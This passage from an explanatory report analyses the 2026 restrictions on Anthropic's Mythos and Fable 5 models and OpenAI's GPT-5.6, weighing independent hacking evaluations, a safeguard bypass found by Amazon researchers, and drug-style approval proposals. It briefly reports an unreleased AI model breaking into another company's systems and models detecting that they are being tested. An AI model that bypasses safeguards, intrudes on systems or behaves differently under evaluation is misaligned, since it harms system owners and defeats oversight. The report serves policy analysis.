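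### What the restriction cost and what it brought in

Whether the restriction shows that Anthropic was worried depends on its net cost, and outsiders know some parts of that much better than others.

| Item | Size | How well outsiders know it |
|---|---|---|
| Free use for partners | Up to $100 million at list prices | Anthropic announced the limit, but not what the usage cost it |
| Donations to open-source groups | $4 million | Well |
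| Lost sales | Anything from almost nothing to over $1 billion | Hardly at all |
| Lost lead over rivals | Part of a lead of several months | From Amodei's own estimate |
| Later fees from partners | $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) put in and $125 per million produced | The price is public, but not the volume |
| Publicity and goodwill | Probably large | Nobody has measured it |

Of the restriction's costs to Anthropic, lost sales matter most. Fortune (2026) put the company's revenue at an annual rate of $30 billion in April, and The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* put it at over $47 billion by the June release. At the average of those rates, nine weeks of revenue would be about $6.7 billion. Nobody outside the company can say how much a general release would have raised sales, but if the increase would have been 10%, the restriction cost about $670 million in revenue,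 and if 20%, about $1.3 billion.

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That month Anthropic had said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. But rivals would have been catching up anyway, so Anthropic's actual loss was the customers it could have won while it was ahead.

Amodei was also replying to a critic from a safety advocacy group, which gave him a reason to stress the sacrifice. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used its prospectus for investors to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

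Suppose the restriction cost Anthropic $600 million, net of the value of publicity and goodwill, and a disaster traced to the model would have cost it $20 billion. The restriction would then imply only that Anthropic put the chance of such a disaster above 3%. If the publicity was worth as much as the lost sales, the restriction would imply nothing about Anthropic's estimate of that chance.

### Did Anthropic have enough computers?

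Anthropic may have given up little by restricting the model, because it couldn't have served it widely anyway. Before the April announcement, the company accidentally made public a draft blog post about Mythos. According to The Information, the draft described the model as very expensive to serve and said Anthropic would have to make it much more efficient before any general release.

Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* points out that Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing models. It adds that Anthropic had another commercial motive for keeping Mythos Preview from the public, because doing so would make the model harder to copy and help Anthropic keep its prices up. Rivals can train cheaper models on a stronger model's answers, and Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

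Anthropic found more capacity that spring. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* describes a deal for all the computing power in SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis.

But a shortage doesn't explain everything Anthropic did. A company that only wanted to save computing power could have raised the price or limited each customer's usage. It would have had little reason to give away up to $100 million of usage, or to care whether its partners were looking for security flaws or writing ordinary software.

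The events of June are better evidence of Anthropic's motives. By then Anthropic could offer Fable 5 to everyone, but still kept Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Anthropic describes the two as configurations of the same model, so they should need similar computing power. They differed in their safeguards, which suggests that the company really was worried about misuse.

The shortage might still explain why the general release came in June rather than April. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards, but on 2 June it wrote that it had yet to develop them. Fable 5 came out seven days later, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards may have been almost ready on 2 June, or Anthropic may have accepted weaker ones than it had wanted. The new computing capacity and the approaching share sale are also plausible reasons for the date.

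### What independent tests found

Some outsiders could test the model, so the public could judge the danger without relying on Anthropic's behaviour. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

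AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an attack on industrial systems.

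In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company attack could be chance, but no model had completed the industrial attack before.

The broadest review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single index. Most of them measure how well a model exploits flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

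Some people had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at hacking. Epoch AI found that these people were often looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Project Glasswing's partners had a stronger version.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were spending much more on the search, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in finding flaws were that it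 raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. If public models were already good at finding flaws, exploiting them was the harder step for most attackers. Epoch AI's review found a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which supports the more worrying half of Anthropic's claim.

None of this shows what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model in April. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 came out without causing a catastrophe, but it was weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. As with the drugs the FDA refused, there is no record of any harm the restriction may have prevented.

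### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and agreed that 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

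Less than three weeks before Fable 5 came out, maintainers had fixed only about one in seven of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Restricting the model gave defenders a head start, but most of the known flaws in open-source software remained unfixed when the public got access to a similar model. A longer restriction would probably have helped more if Anthropic had also paid people to write the fixes.

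### Was it marketing?

Many sceptics thought that Anthropic was advertising. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also complains that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a similar early complaint that Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate.

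Others accepted that the model was good but thought people were exaggerating the danger. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that, in outside tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed just as good at finding flaws and writing exploits. A source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said the main change was that Mythos could find more with less detailed instructions. That is still concerning because it lets less skilled people do the same work.

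Epoch AI gives Schneier some support on finding flaws, but not on exploiting them. Anthropic also had a good reason to withhold details, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. For many of the flaws, it instead published a cryptographic hash, which works like a fingerprint for the details. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that the company had them in April.

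In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin replies to critics who thought his coverage had been too alarmist. He sees a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's abilities, and argues that the less impressive benchmark results leave out some of what matters.

A delay is normally weaker evidence of danger when it brings the developer publicity. But Anthropic gave the model to AISI and to competitors such as Google, and they could have exposed exaggerated claims, making the publicity damaging. So even if Anthropic wanted attention, it had good reason to claim only what it expected testing to confirm. The partners may have been reluctant to criticise a company that was giving them free access, so AISI's results deserve more weight than the partners' praise.

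### The precedent of GPT-2

Sceptics could point to OpenAI's earlier warning about GPT-2, a text-writing model. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to produce convincing fake text. Fortune notes that Amodei was working at OpenAI at the time. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

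GPT-2 itself did little visible harm, and many people came to regard the warning about it as a false alarm. That doesn't prove the fear was unreasonable, and later models did become very good at writing fake text.

A false alarm makes the next warning less convincing. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to use the sharp alarm described earlier or the loose one, which stops 12 times as many safe products. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. After one false alarm, outsiders should think it 92% likely that the developer uses the loose alarm, and the ratio for its next warning falls to about 1.7.

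A correct warning wouldn't restore trust, because a developer that warns too readily would probably have flagged the dangerous product too. The developer can regain trust only by releasing harmless products without a warning. By that standard, Anthropic was in a better position in 2026 than OpenAI's history might suggest, because it had publicly released many earlier models and Mythos Preview was the first it had publicly called too risky to release.

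The two warnings also differed in what they cost the developer and in how easily outsiders could check them. OpenAI gave up little revenue by withholding GPT-2, because it wasn't selling the model. Its warning was about how people might use fake text, which nobody could test in advance, whereas a software company can confirm a flaw in its own code within days.

### How governments responded

Governments took the restriction seriously, but many thought they needed independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI was well placed to provide it because it had early access and had been running the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models. Countries without such a body had to rely much more on what Anthropic told them.

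Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials when it announced the restriction. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urged policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk that needed urgent action. The warning also covered the wider trend, since models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills in 2025. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, so restricting one model could only delay the risk.

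The warning also made Anthropic's next release harder to defend. In April the company had told officials that a model of this class was too dangerous for the public, and in June it asked them to believe that new safeguards had solved the problem. AISI's published tests had measured Mythos Preview's capabilities, not the strength of Fable 5's safeguards. Later in June the US government issued an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the events behind the order to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, whose cloud business was one of Project Glasswing's launch partners.

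## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: releases held up by the US government

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the US government restricted Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order announcing a voluntary way to review such models. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

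The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) lets developers ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Early access is partly meant to help these partners secure critical infrastructure. The order also bars using these provisions to create any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

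A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 60 days the government gave up were probably less useful than the 30 it kept. In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, described earlier, if the first 30 days of testing halve the testers' uncertainty, the next 60 remove only another quarter of the original uncertainty. A 14-day review would remove about a third.

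### The designation and the wait

Suppose developers finish 100 frontier models. Twenty score above the hacking threshold and are therefore covered, and four of those 20 have safeguards too weak for what the model can do. The chance that a model is dangerous in this way is 4% across all 100 models and 20% among the covered ones. The designation has a likelihood ratio of 6, because it applies to all four dangerous models and to only 16 of the 96 others.

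If every covered model has to wait 30 days, the wait doesn't help identify the dangerous ones. A wait beyond 30 days would be more informative. If testers found problems in three of the four dangerous models and in one of the 16 sound ones, and asked those developers to wait longer, a covered model still waiting after 30 days would have a 75% chance of being dangerous.

However, officials keep the designation secret. The test and the threshold are classified, and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Even a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The public may see only a release date. Because the review is voluntary, a model released without one may have scored below the threshold, or its developer may have declined to take part.

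The government acted against Fable 5 before either the test or the rules for the review were ready. The agencies had until 1 August to finish both.

### Fable 5's withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Beforehand, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and outside organisations had attacked the model's safeguards. Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive* reported that, according to Anthropic, none of them found a universal bypass, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

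Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials including the Treasury secretary about it, and on Friday 12 June the White House held a series of meetings involving the president, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026).

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department under export controls, the rules that restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The company had about 90 minutes' notice, Quartz (2026) reported, and no reliable way to check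 users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were over 100 of them, including federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after about 19 days off the market.

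### How serious was the bypass?

The Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and reviewed the report, told the Washington Examiner that the test scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code".

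Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could identify the same flaws when given the same problems, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It lists eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

If that is right, the demonstration was not evidence that the bypass had unlocked the special abilities of Mythos 5. Every model without those abilities could produce the same demonstration as a model with them, so its likelihood ratio was 1.

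The bypass showed that the safeguards had failed to block something they were meant to block, but it may be only weak evidence of worse failures. Anthropic deliberately sets its safeguards to block many harmless requests, as a safety margin, and regards the Amazon bypass as an intrusion into that margin. It also thinks nobody can make a model completely immune to bypasses. Suppose one heavily guarded model in ten has a serious weakness, and testers find a minor bypass in 90% of those models and in 60% of the rest. Finding a minor bypass in a model would then raise the chance that it has a serious weakness from 10% to only about 14%.

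Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Amazon had good reason to play down any problem with Fable 5, because it had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplied much of its computing power. Jassy raised the problem anyway, which is some evidence that Amazon took the bypass seriously, though an Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks.

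David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and co-chair of a presidential council on science and technology, gave the fullest account of the administration's view in a post on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the post. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. By his account, the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem. In his view, a company that had called Mythos a cyberweapon couldn't dismiss a way around the safeguards on it as minor.

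The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic publicly objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Unless Anthropic could have produced a fix within hours, the officials were in effect asking for a withdrawal. Whether that was reasonable depends on how dangerous the bypass was, and the published evidence on that favours Anthropic.

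Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. A tripwire that any bypass sets off would work like a gate, because testers can find a bypass in almost any model.

### Was there another reason?

The bypass explains the action against Fable 5 better than the action against Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was used only by trusted partners.

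Semafor reported a second motive, which Tom's Hardware and the Washington Examiner repeated. According to its source, officials suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That suspicion would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 and why it was about nationality, and it fits the government's decision to let American organisations have Mythos 5 back first. But an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House hadn't mentioned Chinese access in its talks about the bypass, and the public has seen no evidence of such access.

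Others suspected the June order was revenge. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme concern for national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). David Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes.

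Kahn also quotes people who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its model as too dangerous for the public. They have a point, because officials without the time or expertise to judge a bypass would naturally rely on what the developer had said in April. But if the officials did so, their order partly reflected Anthropic's own warning, and outsiders who had already taken that warning into account should not count it twice.

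### The new safeguard

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases Fable 5 may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledges this but doesn't say how many. Attacks are rare among programming requests, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many more innocent users than attackers. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt to use the bypass, and the classifier stops 99% of those and an extra 1% of everything else. Out of a million requests, it would stop 99 attempts and about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about 1% of the requests it stopped would be attacks.

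The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, which had supposedly been too weak for Fable 5 to stay on sale.

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for that verdict. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the June order. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which doesn't explain what had been wrong or what had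 changed.

Anthropic had good reason to accept the classifier even though it thought the fix unnecessary. It had filed confidentially to sell shares earlier that month, and investors would worry about a company whose best product the government could switch off. Its willingness to add the classifier therefore isn't an admission that the bypass was serious.

### A severity scale for bypasses

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because nobody had agreed on how to rate a bypass's severity. Anthropic has proposed a method and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Testers would score each bypass on four criteria. The last column applies these criteria to the Amazon bypass, using public information.

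| Criterion | Low score | High score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts | Low, on Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow set of tasks | Works for many kinds of attack | Low, according to Anthropic |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try | Unclear |
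| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge | Already widely known | Unclear; researchers reported it within three days of the launch |

The first criterion would do the most to make an alarm informative, because any result that weaker models can match scores low on it. If officials had used it on 12 June, they could have run the same requests on GPT-5.5 before deciding.

It could also make people complacent. Each powerful model released to the public raises the baseline of "existing tools", so the same bypass would score lower in 2027 than in 2026 even if attackers could do just as much damage with it. Google's safety framework has a similar weakness, since it treats rivals' releases as a reason to accept more risk.

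The proposal doesn't yet explain how to combine the four scores or who would check them, and a developer that scored its own bypasses would have a reason to score them low. It provides for an immediate response only to the most severe bypasses, such as those attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It doesn't set a score at which a government should step in.

### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was off the market, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like"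 capability.

OpenAI agreed and launched the model on 26 June in what it called a limited preview. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at about 20. The government was approving customers one by one, according to Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* (2026). OpenAI described the process more mildly, saying that it sent names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

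GPT-5.6 didn't need to be held back under OpenAI's own safety framework. Its strongest version, Sol, found the beginnings of an exploit in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but never produced a working one, so OpenAI judged it to be below the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had also used 700,000 GPU hours trying to break the model's safeguards.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. If the changes fixed real weaknesses, the delay was useful, even though the public learned little from it.

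The length of this delay is unusually clear because Altman wrote on the day of the preview that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The request therefore delayed general release by 13 days. Outsiders don't know the planned release dates for OpenAI's later model Astra or for Mythos Preview.

It is less clear who was responsible for the delay. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the model. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop*, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. If so, OpenAI delayed the release because of what it believed or feared. But OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and didn't want the process to become the "long-term default". According to sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick had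 also called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval.

Altman had also just seen officials take Anthropic's best model off the market, so a request from them would have been hard to refuse, whatever the law allowed. But Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 order.

### What the two delays revealed

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
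|---|---|---|
| Published standard | None | None |
| Reason | A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, and perhaps Chinese access to Mythos | Hacking ability close to that of Mythos |
| Where the public learned it | Anthropic, David Sacks's post and unnamed sources | OpenAI and unnamed sources |
| Comparable models | Others that could produce the same exploit stayed on sale | Fable 5 had gone on general release 17 days earlier |
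| Cost to the officials | Criticism, perhaps offset by the satisfaction of punishing an opponent | Criticism, including from Trump's allies |

The government treated models inconsistently in both cases. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could produce the demonstration that had worried officials about Fable 5, yet both stayed on sale. If Mythos-like ability justified a staged launch for GPT-5.6, it should also have justified one for Fable 5 on 9 June, though Anthropic had already held back its models of that class for nine weeks. Officials may have become more cautious after the Amazon report, which would be reasonable, but it would mean that the delay to GPT-5.6 depended partly on its launch date.

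The GPT-5.6 request is nevertheless the better evidence that officials were worried. This administration had promised to free AI companies from regulation, so restricting one was embarrassing. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, responded to the OpenAI request by warning that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". A venture capitalist called the restrictions "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Officials also had much less to gain politically from delaying OpenAI than from delaying Anthropic, since OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon while Anthropic was in a dispute with the department.

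If officials' restrictions were as accurate as the sharp alarm described earlier, a restriction would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 64%. But if officials restricted 40% of the safe models made by a company they disliked, instead of 5%, a restriction on one of that company's models would raise the chance only to 18%. Nobody outside the government knows which case applied to Anthropic, so outsiders should have treated its 19 days off the market as weaker evidence of danger than OpenAI's 13-day delay.

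Even the OpenAI delay mostly showed how capable officials thought GPT-5.6 was, and it provided no evidence that the model's safeguards were weak. People who followed OpenAI's announcements learned little from the delay, because the company had already said that GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos on an important hacking test.

### The Cato Institute's criticism

The libertarian Cato Institute opposes premarket approval for AI but thinks the government's improvised version is worse. It argues that outsiders don't know what made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what later made them safe enough. A formal regulator would have to give technical reasons tied to particular risks, and companies could challenge them. In this case, a private company raised the alarm, the government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert report, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato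 expects companies that decline the voluntary tests to face retaliation.

Cato is somewhat generous to the FDA, which for a long time kept most of its refusal letters from the public. But when the FDA refused a drug, it at least sent the company a letter listing the faults, while the letter Anthropic received didn't describe the problem the company was supposed to fix.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes a similar complaint from the political right, arguing that the June order had in fact created compulsory approval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, also makes this complaint and adds that officials could secretly choose one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other.

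### The case for acting fast

The best defence of the Fable 5 order is that officials couldn't safely wait for proof. Hundreds of millions of people could use the model, and if the bypass had been as serious as officials feared, attackers might have found it too. A withdrawal is easy to reverse, but a company can't undo a break-in by withdrawing the model afterwards.

Suppose taking Fable 5 off the market for 19 days cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million, and a major attack would have cost $25 billion. The withdrawal would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 2% chance of preventing such an attack. Officials who had read an alarming report from one of the world's largest cloud companies could easily have put the chance higher.

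Officials also had reasons for secrecy. Attackers might have learned the bypass from a detailed public explanation before Anthropic could block it. If officials had intelligence about a Chinese group, publishing it might have exposed their source. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

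This defence is stronger for the first few days than for later ones. Experts could probably have found out quickly whether other models produced the same results, and the chance of preventing a disaster would then have looked much smaller. There was also less need to conceal the bypass once Anthropic had blocked it. Anthropic published its account on 30 June, and the government could have published one too.

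The FDA can start a clinical hold with a telephone call but must give written reasons within 30 days, which shows that a regulator can act quickly and still explain itself. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department could have acted just as fast on 12 June and would have owed Anthropic a full explanation by 12 July. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow similar temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review, and several bills would now put such powers into law.

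A government that acts on a 2% chance of disaster will usually be acting against a safe product. If officials withdrew 50 models on evidence of that strength, on average only one withdrawal would prevent a disaster. The policy might still be right, but a single withdrawal wouldn't mean that the model was probably dangerous.

### The framework since August

The agencies finished the framework for voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies.

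The public hasn't seen the framework. Many people had expected officials to publish it, because the order classifies the hacking test and the threshold but not the framework. One official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework is supposed to cover how the government protects a developer's secrets during a review and which trusted partners get early access. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the process and allied governments don't know what it contains.

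A good reason to hide the test itself is that a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the designation. That reason doesn't apply to the length of a review, the grounds for extending one, or the names of models already reviewed.

Secrecy also favours the companies that were briefed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that the others might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reported that smaller developers had complained about this. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from both left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left out the developers of open-source models.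 Reviewing those models before release matters more because anyone can download and run them, so the government couldn't withdraw one as it withdrew Fable 5.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. If an American model now comes out a month late, the public can't tell whether the NSA spent that month testing it or the developer was short of computers, unless the developer or an official explains.

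## Proposals for premarket approval of AI models

After the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, critics on both left and right complained that the United States now had an approval system for AI with no published rules. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three proposals for such rules. All three borrow from drug regulation, which only partly suits AI.

### Where the drug model fits badly

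Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because the regulator can tell what the product is, who makes it, what is likely to go wrong and whether anyone is testing it. Each of these is harder to determine for frontier AI.

A drug is the same molecule in every pill, but developers and their customers keep changing AI models. Extra training can change which requests a model refuses, and software built around it can add capabilities. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. If five developers each finished six models a year and each review took 30 days, two or three reviews would be under way at any time. If 1,000 updates a year also needed 30-day reviews, more than 80 reviews would be under way at any time.

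It is also harder to learn from experience with a product that keeps changing. Reviewers can pool the records of thousands of patients who took one molecule, but they can't as easily combine incidents from a hundred versions of a model, each with different tools and safeguards.

Unknown kinds of harm are a more serious problem. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and how to measure it. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. But a model with 300 million users could cause a disaster by helping just one of them. Testers would need about 900 million harmless trials to show with the same confidence that the risk per user was below one in 300 million.

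That calculation also assumes that the testers know which disaster to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. They don't conclude from this that regulators should assume the worst, because anyone can imagine a model ending the world, and that alone can't justify the strictest possible rule.

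A drug mainly harms the people who take it, but an attacker can use an AI model to harm people who have never used it, in countries whose regulators never reviewed it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicine. Developers might move to countries with weaker rules. In drug regulation, however, European countries that once had looser standards than the United States tightened them.

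Finally, a model can do harm before its release. A drug that fails its trials does no harm in storage, and hardly anyone would want to steal it. Thieves might well want a dangerous model's weights, and an unreleased model can do harm even if nobody steals it. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems, and a gate just before release would have come too late to stop it. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or even for operating the data centres where they train such models.

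### What could be kept

Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophe the two greatest obstacles, but they don't regard either as permanent. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice an unreported project, and the expense may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise.

Supervision would still need people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while METR's team inside Anthropic has six.

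The FDA's history suggests building a regime in stages. The 1906 Act let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but gave it no general veto. Premarket review followed in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could similarly learn what to measure from registration, test reports and incident reports before they have to decide on approvals. They admit the plan's weakness is that the first catastrophe might be unrecoverable.

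The evidence has improved unevenly since these proposals were published. Testers can now watch a model take over a simulated company network, so a regulator could base a decision about hacking on something close to the real danger. Biology tests still rely on substitutes such as written plans. Tests of whether a model would act against human wishes are less reliable still, because models increasingly detect that they are being tested. For now, a gate would therefore suit hacking risks best.

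### Approval before training, and evidence on demand

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) addresses harm that occurs before a model is released. It proposes two gates for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment, with monitoring afterwards.

The training gate would let a regulator check a developer's security before there was a model to steal, but reviewers would have only a plan to judge. A delay at that gate could be a good reason to worry about the developer, but it would be much weaker evidence about the model.

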